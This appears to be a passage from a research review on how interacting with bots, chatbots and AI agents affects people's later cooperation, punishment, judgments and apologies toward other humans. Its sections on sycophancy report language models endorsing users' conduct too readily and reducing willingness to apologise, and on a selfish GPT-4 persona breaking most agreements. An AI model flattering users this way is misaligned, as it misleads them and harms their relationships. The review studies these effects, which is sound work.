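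Even that third is uncertain, because the experiment randomly assigned the labels but not the empathy. A warm-hearted person probably feels more empathy for any partner and cooperates more with everyone, which would be enough to make empathy and cooperation correlate. Harrell and Traeger did not measure people's general empathy beforehand, which they list as a limitation. Their analysis also used empathy for the first partner, so it does not show that people felt less empathy for the second.

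Another suggested cause is that people may find bots predictable, so switching to a human feels risky and they defect to protect themselves. The cause is still largely unknown, so "emotional spillover" is best read as a name for the label's effect.

### Adjusting for the first game

Harrell and Traeger adjusted their analysis of the second game for how each participant had behaved in the first, to separate the spillover from people's general tendency to cooperate. This adjustment is a problem because the label and the script had already changed how people behaved in the first game.

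Suppose people cooperate in two fewer rounds when they play a bot, so that someone who would cooperate seven times with a supposed human does so only five times with a bot. The adjustment compares people who cooperated equally often in the first game, for instance seven times. But those who cooperated seven times with a bot would have cooperated nine times with a supposed human. They are more generous than the people they are compared with, which makes the bot look less harmful than it was.

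The adjustment also excludes one possible form of carry-over. People may get used to defecting against a bot and then keep the habit with the next partner, and an analysis that holds the habit constant leaves out its effect.

In this example, both problems shrink the bot effect that Harrell and Traeger found, so the true effect would be larger than their estimate. The same reasoning applies to tit for tat, which raised cooperation in the first game, and to constant defection, which lowered it. The direction of the error is uncertain, though, because some people defect against a bot only because it is a bot. Their behaviour with it is a poorer guide to their character, so a single adjustment for everyone can err either way. Simply comparing how often each group cooperated in the second game would avoid the problem, because people were assigned to groups at random. The data are public, so anyone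 can make this comparison.

### Simple scripts and short games

The bots in these experiments could not talk, explain their choices or apologise for them. Participants saw only a picture of a robot and its moves. Harrell and Traeger expect that conversational AI might have different effects, because communication is known to promote cooperation between people.

The experiments were also short. Participants took about ten minutes on average to complete Study 1 and thirteen to complete Study 2, so an effect that lasted to the end of the second game lasted a few minutes. The second game had the same rules as the first and followed it almost immediately, so participants may have learned what to expect from other players of this particular game rather than a more general way of treating people. Ben's refusal to swap parking spaces would come hours later and in a different kind of situation.

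Another difference is who receives the money. Participants with a bot partner were not told what would happen to its earnings, and some may have thought that money paid to a bot was wasted. An agent like Anna's has a principal who receives the gains. This difference may matter less than it seems. Harrell and Traeger cite earlier research in which people cooperated less with bots even when a third person received the bot's earnings.

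### A group experiment that found no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked for the same kind of effect in groups and did not find it. They analysed the choices of 236 people who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one program. Some groups believed the program was human (114 people) and the rest knew it was an AI (122 people).

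Each of the four group members received 100 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to each member. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Afterwards, each participant played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly with another member of the same group.

Mutzner and colleagues found neither of the effects they had predicted, which were that an AI label would reduce contributions and that this reduction would persist into the second game. Under both labels, people contributed around 40 to 50 tokens at the start and around 30 to 40 at the end. Participants gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round. The researchers call this pattern "normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same rules of reciprocity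 whichever label the fourth member had. They do not claim that people see AI as morally equal to humans.

The estimated difference between the labels was about half a token, with a 90% interval from 3.9 tokens less in the AI groups to 2.9 tokens more. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, adds "Bounded" to the title and tests for equivalence within 5 tokens either way (about 0.24 standard deviations). The interval falls within those limits.

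However, it covers the gap in one round between people who contributed the same amount in the previous round. According to the model, 28% of any difference in a person's contributions carries over into the next round. If a new gap of 3.9 tokens arose every round, the total gap would grow to 3.9 / (1 − 0.28), or about 5.4 tokens, which is just outside the limits.

Only 246 of the 310 people who started the group game finished it, because the session ended for the whole group when anyone dropped out. Of the 236 people in the final sample, 44 later said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them did not make the effect of the label significant.

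### Pairs and groups

Harrell and Traeger's participants had one partner at a time, so when that partner was a bot, they had no one else to respond to. In the group game, participants played with one program and two other people. Mutzner and colleagues think the human majority may have weakened the program's effect, and cite an experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

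As a rough calculation, suppose the effect on the log odds is proportional to the share of partners labelled as AI. If one partner in three were labelled, Harrell and Traeger's odds ratio of 0.74 would become 0.90, and 0.48 would become 0.78. Nobody has tested whether the effect scales this way, but if it does, a group experiment needs far more people to detect it.

Participants in the pairs also saw their partner's choice after every round, while those in the groups saw only the total and their own earnings. Suppose a participant in a group contributes 40 tokens and the total is 160. The other three could have given 40 each, or the two humans could have given 60 each and the AI nothing. The participant cannot tell whether the AI was fair or greedy, so they have no particular behaviour to resent or imitate.

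This could explain why the program's script made so little difference. A program that contributes everything raises the average contribution of a participant's three fellow players by 33 tokens, compared with one that contributes nothing. If the participant gives 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in that average, they would give only about 5 tokens more in the next round. The main analysis by Mutzner and colleagues also held constant what the others had contributed. If that figure included the program's contribution, as the total on the screen did, the adjustment removed the main way the script could affect people. The adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, because the unadjusted averages for the different scripts were also close together.

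### Does the null result rule out the earlier effects?

Mutzner and colleagues give no interval for the follow-up Prisoner's Dilemma, but one can be estimated from the group sizes. If about half the people in each group cooperated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points either way. That corresponds to an interval of roughly 0.60 to 1.67 around an odds ratio of 1.

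The Study 2 figure of 0.74 is well inside that interval. A sample of this size would detect a fall in cooperation from 50% to 43% only about one time in five. The Study 1 figure of 0.48 is outside the interval, but it came from pairs where both people had met the same kind of partner. The real interval is probably somewhat wider, because people who played in the same group tend to behave alike. But people from the AI groups cooperated slightly more than the others, which moves the interval upwards and brings 0.74 closer to its lower edge.

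The follow-up game also tested something slightly different, because the partner was supposedly a member of the participant's own group, whereas Dev is an outsider. The game had only one round, so it could not have shown the effect of constant defection, which took three or four rounds to appear in Harrell and Traeger's studies.

The ten rounds of group play are stronger evidence, but mainly about how people treat an AI while they are dealing with it. In Harrell and Traeger's first game, cooperation with bots was lower by roughly 0.36 standard deviations in Study 2 and 0.58 in Study 1 (the log odds ratios multiplied by 0.55). Both figures are above the 0.24 limit, so the group result is evidence against a penalty of that size whenever an AI is present, but not against one a third as large, which one AI among three fellow players might produce. The two sets of results can therefore both be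 right, and a larger group experiment in which people see each member's contribution would show whether they are.

### Follow-ups with language models

Nobody appears to have repeated Harrell and Traeger's design with an LLM as the first partner. The closest experiment is in *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025). Its 158 participants solved a complex language task with either a person or an LLM-based assistant, and then played dictator games. Those who had worked with the assistant were less prosocial afterwards, but only if they identified as female. A mediation analysis suggested that these women's lower trust in the assistant's benevolence explained the effect.

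The experiment has one advantage over the bot studies in that the second task was unlike the first, so a change in generosity could not simply reflect what people had learned about the rules of one game. But the result comes from a subgroup, women. If women made up half the sample, each condition had only about 40 of them, enough to detect a fairly large effect (about 0.6 standard deviations) but not a small one. Harrell and Traeger checked for a difference between men and women in two samples of more than 2,000 people each and found none. Their tasks were very different from this experiment's, so this does not refute the finding, but it is a reason to wait for a larger study.

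Interacting with a person may also affect how people later treat a machine. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov report in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* that people cooperated especially readily with an LLM after interacting with a human. If so, the order of partners matters in any experiment where the same person interacts with both a human and a machine.

Conversation could also weaken the effect of the bot label. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games in a laboratory with either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or another person. Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the model as with a person. The model usually opened by cooperating and rarely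 defected first, so it was closer to Harrell and Traeger's tit-for-tat bot than to their greedy one.

If people carry over their coldness toward silent bots, they should carry over less of it after playing with a cooperative agent that can talk. But people still treated the model differently from a human partner. When participants could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human was tit for tat, which an estimated 40% played. With the model, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human, and none were estimated to play tit for tat. These estimates are rough because cooperation was so common that the two strategies often looked the same. Someone who went on to cooperate unconditionally with a stranger might be more generous, or easier to exploit. The experiment cannot show whether people would do this, because Anwar and Georgalos gave each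 participant only one kind of partner.

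## Experiments on unfair AI decisions, chatbots and later treatment of people

Harrell and Traeger's participants played the same game twice, but in other researchers' experiments, people did one task with a machine and then a different one with a person. These experiments also cover behaviour that a Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out, such as punishing a cheat, judging someone's work and apologising after a quarrel.

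### Punishing a cheat after unfair treatment by an AI

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 people. Each participant first received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a person, chosen at random. In a second game, the participant decided how to divide resources with other players, one of whom had acted selfishly. The participant could either accept a smaller payment to punish the selfish player or take a larger one and leave that player unpunished.

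Zhang and colleagues call the costly option prosocial punishment. The punisher gives something up and gets nothing back, but if the punishment teaches the selfish player to behave better, whoever deals with that player next benefits. This is a little like paying into the common project in a public goods game. Some people may punish out of spite, though, so the measure captures willingness to pay to enforce a norm rather than general kindness.

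In all four experiments, people punished less after an unfair AI than after an unfair human. The odds ratios follow from the percentages.

| Experiment | People | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% | 0.57 |
| 2a | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| 2b | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 0.52 |

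The rates are probably so much higher after Experiment 1 because Zhang and colleagues added a fair player to the second game. The costly option now rewarded the fair player as well as punishing the selfish one. This makes the option easier to see as a good deed, but it also makes it harder to tell whether an unfair AI made people less keen to punish or less keen to reward fairness.

The odds ratio stayed close to 0.5 despite this and several other changes. Experiment 2a took place a year before ChatGPT's release and Experiment 2b a year after, so growing familiarity with chatbots seems to have made little difference. In Experiment 3, the first game allocated time instead of money, and choices in the second game had real consequences.

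Zhang and colleagues propose blame as the explanation. In Experiments 2a and 2b, people blamed the AI less than the human for the same unfair treatment, and those who assigned less blame had less desire to punish injustice afterwards. *For Me or Against Me* supports the finding that people blame AI less. Across six experiments, people thought an unfavourable decision was fairer if an AI had made it, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI bias.

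If a greedy neighbour had taken the loading bay for the whole morning, Ben might still be angry enough the next day to confront someone who jumps a queue. If he shrugs off the greedy agent because it is only software, he may shrug off the queue-jumper too. Longoni, Kyung and Cian (2024), three of the researchers behind the experiments, argue that outrage and blame help people to spot injustice and hold wrongdoers to account.

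### What a fair AI would have shown

Everyone in these experiments was treated unfairly, so the experiments could not test whether people also punish less after a fair AI than after a fair human. If they did, the cause would be contact with a machine rather than blame. Harrell and Traeger later addressed this gap by including neutral and cooperative bots.

Because no group received fair treatment as a baseline, the results fit two explanations. An unfair AI may have weakened people's response to injustice, as the word "indifference" suggests. Or an unfair human may have strengthened it, because anger at the first person carried over to the second. Lower blame towards the AI is consistent with both. If the second explanation is right, the AI had little effect on people.

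### Judging someone's work after working with a chatbot

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of believing that a partner is an AI rather than a person, when the partner does nothing unfair. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner, and the ten best captions could win a $25 bonus. The partner was always GPT-4, but some participants believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor ("Im bearly full!"), from 1 to 10.

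Harrell and Traeger used the same partner under both labels, which almost isolates the effect of what participants believed about it. The one difference is that the researchers adjusted the model's instructions to make Alex sound human. They also checked whether one group had become harder to please because it had seen better captions. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from both groups equally funny.

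People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor's caption lower ratings. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations in the first study, which had 500 participants. In the second, it was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they expected only the researchers to see it, so politeness towards Taylor can't explain much of the effect. A gap of 0.24 means someone from the AI group would give a lower rating than someone from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. On the same scale, the label effect in Harrell and Traeger's Study 2 is about 0.17, and the effects in the four punishment experiments are between 0.3 and 0.4.

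The second study's main analysis included only the 69% of participants who passed a comprehension check. Dropping people after random assignment can make groups less comparable, but the results were similar when Tey and colleagues included everyone.

One possible explanation, suggested by Tey and colleagues, is that participants' demanding attitude towards the supposed AI carried over to Taylor. In the conversations, participants were more demanding towards the supposed AI than towards Alex (by 0.53 standard deviations) and treated it more as a tool (by 0.41). They asked it for more captions and wrote slightly fewer themselves. They were also less warm towards it, though about as polite.

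The same label could have separately caused both the demanding tone and the harsh rating, so finding both does not prove that one caused the other. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a few pleasant minutes with Alex may have made people kinder to the next participant. Everyone rated the same misspelt pun immediately after the task. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it extends to other settings, such as a manager reading a colleague's report after a morning with a chatbot.

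### An effect found only among women

Pisch and colleagues found a drop in prosociality only among women, a subgroup result that is fragile because the study had only 158 participants. Besides the dictator games, the researchers used implicit association tests, which are timed sorting tasks used to infer attitudes from how quickly people pair concepts.

An effect can be significant in women and not in men even if the two groups respond alike. Suppose a study has 40 women and 40 men in each condition, and the assistant appears to lower women's generosity by 0.45 standard deviations and men's by 0.10. The margin of error for each effect is about 0.44, so only the women's result is significant. But the two effects differ by 0.35, with a margin of error of about 0.62, so the data would be compatible with no difference between women and men. With equal numbers of women and men, the study would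 need about four times as many people to measure this difference as precisely as it now measures the overall effect.

Testing more groups and outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. Two outcomes and two groups give four tests, and if these were independent, at least one would come out significant by chance about 19% of the time. A subgroup result is therefore more convincing if the researchers predicted it before they saw the data.

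Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect on women were 0.2 standard deviations, a comparison of 40 women with 40 other women would detect it only about one time in seven. The estimate would have to be above 0.44, more than double the true effect, to be statistically significant.

Pisch and colleagues' explanation is that the women trusted the assistant's benevolence less. A further difficulty with this explanation is that someone who doubts that an assistant means well has no obvious reason to give less money to a person, unless the doubt spreads to others in general. A larger experiment could measure directly whether it does.

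### Flattering chatbots and apologies

A chatbot's advice can also influence how people treat others. Ben might ask a chatbot whether he was right to refuse Dev's request to swap parking spaces. If it takes his side, he may never apologise to Dev.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with users and flatter them too much. Across 11 models, replies endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. Current systems may flatter users more or less than the models tested, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family.

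The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one saying they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Participants rated their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were 1.45 and 1.03 points lower after flattery in the imagined disputes, and 0.49 points lower in the real ones. The effect was probably smaller for real conflicts because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism.

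One experiment varied whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but flattery affected their willingness to reconcile about equally in both cases. This is almost the reverse of the caption experiment, which kept the partner the same and changed the label. Telling people they are dealing with an AI might prevent some misunderstandings, but it didn't protect them from bad advice.

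It is less clear how much harm flattery did by itself, because it was compared with criticism. Part of the gap may exist because critical replies made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) later compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, whose replies had approving language removed. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other side of a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the earlier gap. However, blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, and if people read the neutral replies as mild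 approval, the two versions would have seemed more alike than they were.

Developers have little commercial reason to make chatbots more critical. Cheng and colleagues' participants were about 13% more inclined to return to a flattering model. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot to try, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

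### Chatbots over weeks and months

Longer studies mostly measure people's social lives rather than their generosity. Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI 12 times over three weeks, and the fourth had no AI. Those with the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations), but they did not spend less time with others. The lower satisfaction fits the researchers' idea that people judge their friends by a higher standard when a chatbot understands them easily, although satisfaction was an exploratory measure. In a separate experiment with 592 people, participants who had just talked to the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to make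 a friend or relative understand them.

A small trial of companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship and emotional support, produced less alarming results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group did on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. A trial of this size would usually detect an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations but often miss one of 0.2.

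Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported more positive effects on their relationships. Their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show this pattern. They may have noticed benefits that the scale missed, or people who like a chatbot may simply rate its influence more favourably.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty of them. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's, and their in-person contact rose by 0.18 more. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result is relevant to ordinary assistants as well as companion apps. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a washing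 machine has one less reason to talk to a neighbour.

The people who gave up AI knew they were doing so and reported their own results, and some may have made a deliberate effort to use the two weeks well. In their written comments, 42.3% described little or no change in their social interactions, and 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Still, the difference in loneliness remained among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment ended.

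Surveys can follow people for longer than experiments, but they don't assign people to groups at random. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used chatbots more for social purposes tended to spend less time with others in person, but the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.17 in standardised terms). The researchers measured both at the second interview, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced time with other people or people with little company turned to chatbots.

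### Machines that help people get on

Machines can also improve how people deal with each other. Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, put 153 people into groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot. The groups built railway routes on tablets for 30 rounds, and if one player failed, the whole group failed the round. After each round, the robot made either a vulnerable remark or a neutral one about the task, or kept silent. Vulnerable remarks in this kind of research include personal disclosures, stories and jokes.

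Participants with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds in the neutral groups and 120 in the silent ones. Most of the extra talk was between humans, who spoke to each other for a total of 178 minutes in the vulnerable-robot groups and 83 minutes in each of the other conditions. Participants with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun.

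People shared the talking more equally when the robot spoke. Traeger and colleagues scored each person from 0, for speaking exactly a third of the time, to 1, for doing all the talking. The average score was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one. Neutral remarks were enough to make the conversation more balanced, but it took vulnerable remarks to increase how much people talked.

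Unlike the flattery experiments, this one compared vulnerable remarks with both neutral remarks and silence, which makes their positive effect easier to interpret. Everyone also knew the robot was a robot. But there were only 51 groups, and talking more is not the same as helping or sharing. Because the robot was present throughout, the experiment shows how it influences a group it belongs to, but not whether members later treat outsiders better.

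Advice from a chatbot can also improve how people treat each other. In *Chatbot or Humanaut*, players of three bargaining games received advice from either generative AI or people. Both made players more prosocial than no advice did, but human advice had a larger effect, and players were willing to pay more for it. One and a half times as many people apologised after talking to Cheng and colleagues' critical model as after talking to the flattering one.

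*The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports that a robot's encouragement led outgroup members to contribute more but reduced supportive behaviour among the ingroup. Perhaps people leave encouragement to a robot that already provides it.

### Blame, habits of address, trust and imitation

The experiments suggest four ways in which contact with a machine could change how someone treats the next person. They differ in whether a better-behaved machine would help and whether the effect depends on people knowing they are dealing with a machine.

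| Mechanism | What causes it | Would a fair, helpful machine avoid it? | Would it happen if people took the machine for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | People hold a machine less responsible for unfairness | Yes | No |
| Habits of address | People give orders to a machine and keep the tone | No | Probably not |
| Trust | People doubt a machine's good intentions, then other people's | In part | Less often |
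| Imitation | People copy a machine's behaviour or adopt its opinions | Yes, and it could do good | Yes |

These mechanisms can have opposite effects. After a greedy agent takes the whole morning, weaker blame would make Ben more lenient towards a queue-jumper. Imitation would make him greedier, and a habit of giving orders would make him harsher towards Dev, who has done nothing wrong. Researchers who measure only one kind of behaviour could therefore miss an effect or get its overall direction wrong.

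Imitation is the explanation with the broadest support. In Harrell and Traeger's studies, a partner's cooperation or defection carried over whichever label the partner had. The flattery experiments also fit, since people adopted the reply's opinion of the quarrel whoever had supposedly written it. The robot experiment fits less well. Traeger and colleagues think the robot's vulnerable remarks made people comfortable enough to talk, which need not involve imitation.

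Habits in how people speak to AI could explain why they judge others more harshly even after working with a helpful AI. Such habits could also contribute to Harrell and Traeger's label effect, but participants in that study only chose moves and never spoke to the bot, so the habit would have to be treating a partner as a tool. The blame explanation fits the punishment experiments, but it has not been tested with a fair AI. The trust explanation is the weakest of the four because it depends on one subgroup in one small sample.

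If people are cold towards machines because they see them as tools, a more humanlike design might reduce that kind of spillover, but some evidence suggests it could introduce another by making people see other humans as less human. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments in which people saw emotionally intelligent machines as more human and then saw other humans as less human. Guingrich and Graziano cite similar work by Kim and McGill (2023), in which people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched one move objects.

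An experiment could test whether dealing with an AI changes how people later treat others through blame or through a habit of treating partners as tools. A partner labelled as an AI or a human would treat participants fairly or unfairly, and participants could then punish a cheat and share money with a stranger. If blame is the cause, the label should matter only after unfair treatment, and mainly for how participants treat the cheat. If people carry over the habit, those treated fairly by an AI should also give the stranger less than those treated fairly by a human.

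## Experiments on dealing with an AI agent or with a person who uses one

Anna's agent affects what she and Ben get from their exchange, even before Ben meets anyone else. Part of the effect comes from how the agent behaves and part from Ben knowing that it is a machine. The machine penalty can therefore cost Anna money, even though she is a person and the agent only acts for her.

### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

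*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when a machine makes the decision but a person still bears the consequences. In the preregistered experiment, 2,905 people played five games in pairs. ChatGPT made some of one player's decisions, and both players received money according to the result.

Three of the five games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ultimatum game and a version of the trust game. The fourth was the Stag Hunt, in which each player earns 8 units if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. In the fifth, a coordination game, players chose from a list of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one.

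In most treatments, participants gave two answers for each decision, one to apply if a person was deciding for their partner and one if ChatGPT was.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pass money on in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
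| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The odds ratio for the Prisoner's Dilemma works out to about 0.75, a milder penalty than Harrell and Traeger's participants imposed on a bot they were playing with (0.35 and 0.52), perhaps because here a person stood to lose.

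The Stag Hunt result suggests that mistrust explains part of the penalty. In this game, even a selfish player should cooperate unless the partner is more likely to defect than not. Participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation.

The mistrust was misplaced in this game, as ChatGPT (a version from early in its first year) always cooperated in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, however, it often passed money on but returned little. Participants got no feedback between games, so they were reacting to what they expected of ChatGPT rather than to how it had treated them.

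ChatGPT's cooperation raised the players' average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the player without AI support benefited most. In this version, each player gets 5 units if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and the other player 1. If Anna and Ben each cooperate 56% of the time, each can expect about 4.4 units. If Anna hands her decision to ChatGPT and Ben cooperates 49% of the time, she can expect about 3.0 and he can expect 6.5. Only about 0.3 of Anna's loss of 1.4 units comes from Ben cooperating less often, and the rest comes from ChatGPT cooperating whatever Ben does.

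Participants did not seem to hold the choice to delegate against their partner. They were about as prosocial when the partner had chosen to use ChatGPT as when a random draw had assigned it the decision. Personalising ChatGPT with the partner's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, did not reduce the penalty.

Disclosure mattered more. In the remaining treatments, participants did not know whether their partner had delegated. They expected many partners to delegate, yet behaved as if they were dealing with a person. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how much they contributed to players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 when people knew a human was deciding, 0.65 when they knew ChatGPT was, and 0.71 when they did not know.

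The comparison may overstate the effect of disclosure, because asking people for two answers invites them to treat the two cases differently, and people who were not told whether their partner had used AI gave only one. Still, users seem to have expected a penalty, since they delegated 41% of decisions when their partner would not find out and 38% when the partner would. Dvorak and colleagues argue that laws requiring disclosure need to be combined with measures that increase trust, such as independent testing.

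### The cost of an AI label in a group

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how much a player loses just by being labelled an AI when others can choose whom to deal with. Groups of three split 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value over time. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI. Participants did not know their own label, so it could not affect how they played.

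In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of 72.5p per round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by those labelled as human. About 71% of the gap came from smaller payments within agreements. The rest came from being left out more often, as players labelled as AI were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled as human. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave 3.3 points to the opponent labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI. The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners.

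Players labelled as AI earned about 12p less even when all three players agreed to the split. Checking only whether people with agents are included in the deal would therefore miss most of the disadvantage.

Godazgar and colleagues told half of the groups that an AI player was acting for itself and the other half that it was acting for a human. The gap was 16.0p under the first description and 14.8p under the second. The data do not quite rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the human, and they cite other bargaining experiments in which people may have been kinder when they knew a person would receive the AI's earnings. But this experiment gives little support for expecting that "I am acting for Anna" will remove the penalty.

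Players in groups where everyone had the AI label earned 76.8p on average, only slightly less than the 80.5p in all-human groups. This suggests that the label mainly shifts money between players and only slightly reduces the total. In mixed groups, the earnings gap was nearly twice as large when humans were in the majority (22.3p) as when supposed AIs were (11.7p). Early users of agents may therefore lose more money by being represented by a machine than people will once everyone has one.

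This can be reconciled with the public goods experiment in which Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut found almost no effect of an AI label. Players in that experiment could not give less to the AI without also giving less to the humans, whereas in bargaining players can offer each opponent a different share.

Real users might not lose 18%, because an actual agent might bargain faster or better than a person and make up the difference. The sample came from one American online panel, and about a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group dropped out or were ineligible for the analysis. If more people left after facing one label than the other, the estimate could be too high or too low.

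### Selfish, kind and fair agents

If people cooperate less with a partner labelled as AI, an agent might overcome this penalty by behaving well. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of good behaviour work, using a preregistered experiment with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each choice, the partners sent each other two messages. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other player 10.

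The partners were either students or agents running on GPT-4. The researchers gave the agents the same rules and prompts for reasoning, but one of three personas:

- The cooperative persona wanted to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own.
- The selfish persona cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair persona cared about fairness and its partner's payoff, but put its own interests somewhat first.

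Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The results below are for that half and show cooperation relative to the rate between two humans.

| Partner | Students' cooperation | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements students broke | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 75.5% | 45.2% | |
| Fair agent | 4 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
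| Cooperative agent | 17 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 27 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Only with the fair agents did participants cooperate at a rate not significantly different from their rate with humans. The rate with fair agents was 4 points lower, with an interval from 13 points lower to 5 points higher, so participants may still have cooperated moderately less with them than with humans.

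People still seem to have felt freer to break a promise to a machine. Students broke agreements with fair agents more often than agreements with other students (56.8% compared with 45.2%). The fair agents seem to have made up for this penalty by being good at reaching agreements, since students reached more agreements with them than with each other. Multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements kept gives about 41% for human partners and 38% for fair agents, a difference close to the 4-point gap in cooperation.

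### Why kindness was not enough

The cooperative agents kept every promise, and students rated them 2.4 for trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agents and −0.6 for human partners. Mistrust therefore can't explain why the students then broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents.

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with them than with humans when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents. According to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a Swiss research foundation, the findings come from nine experiments using four classic games and a new game about returning favours.

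In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each round, a person who expects cooperation gains 10 points by defecting. Guilt may outweigh that gain when the partner is human, but the person has little reason not to defect against a machine that never retaliates. Ophelia Deroy, senior author of *Algorithm exploitation*, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will cooperate "no matter what". She gives the example of drivers who never let autonomous cars join the traffic. The cars would then cause jams that delay everybody.

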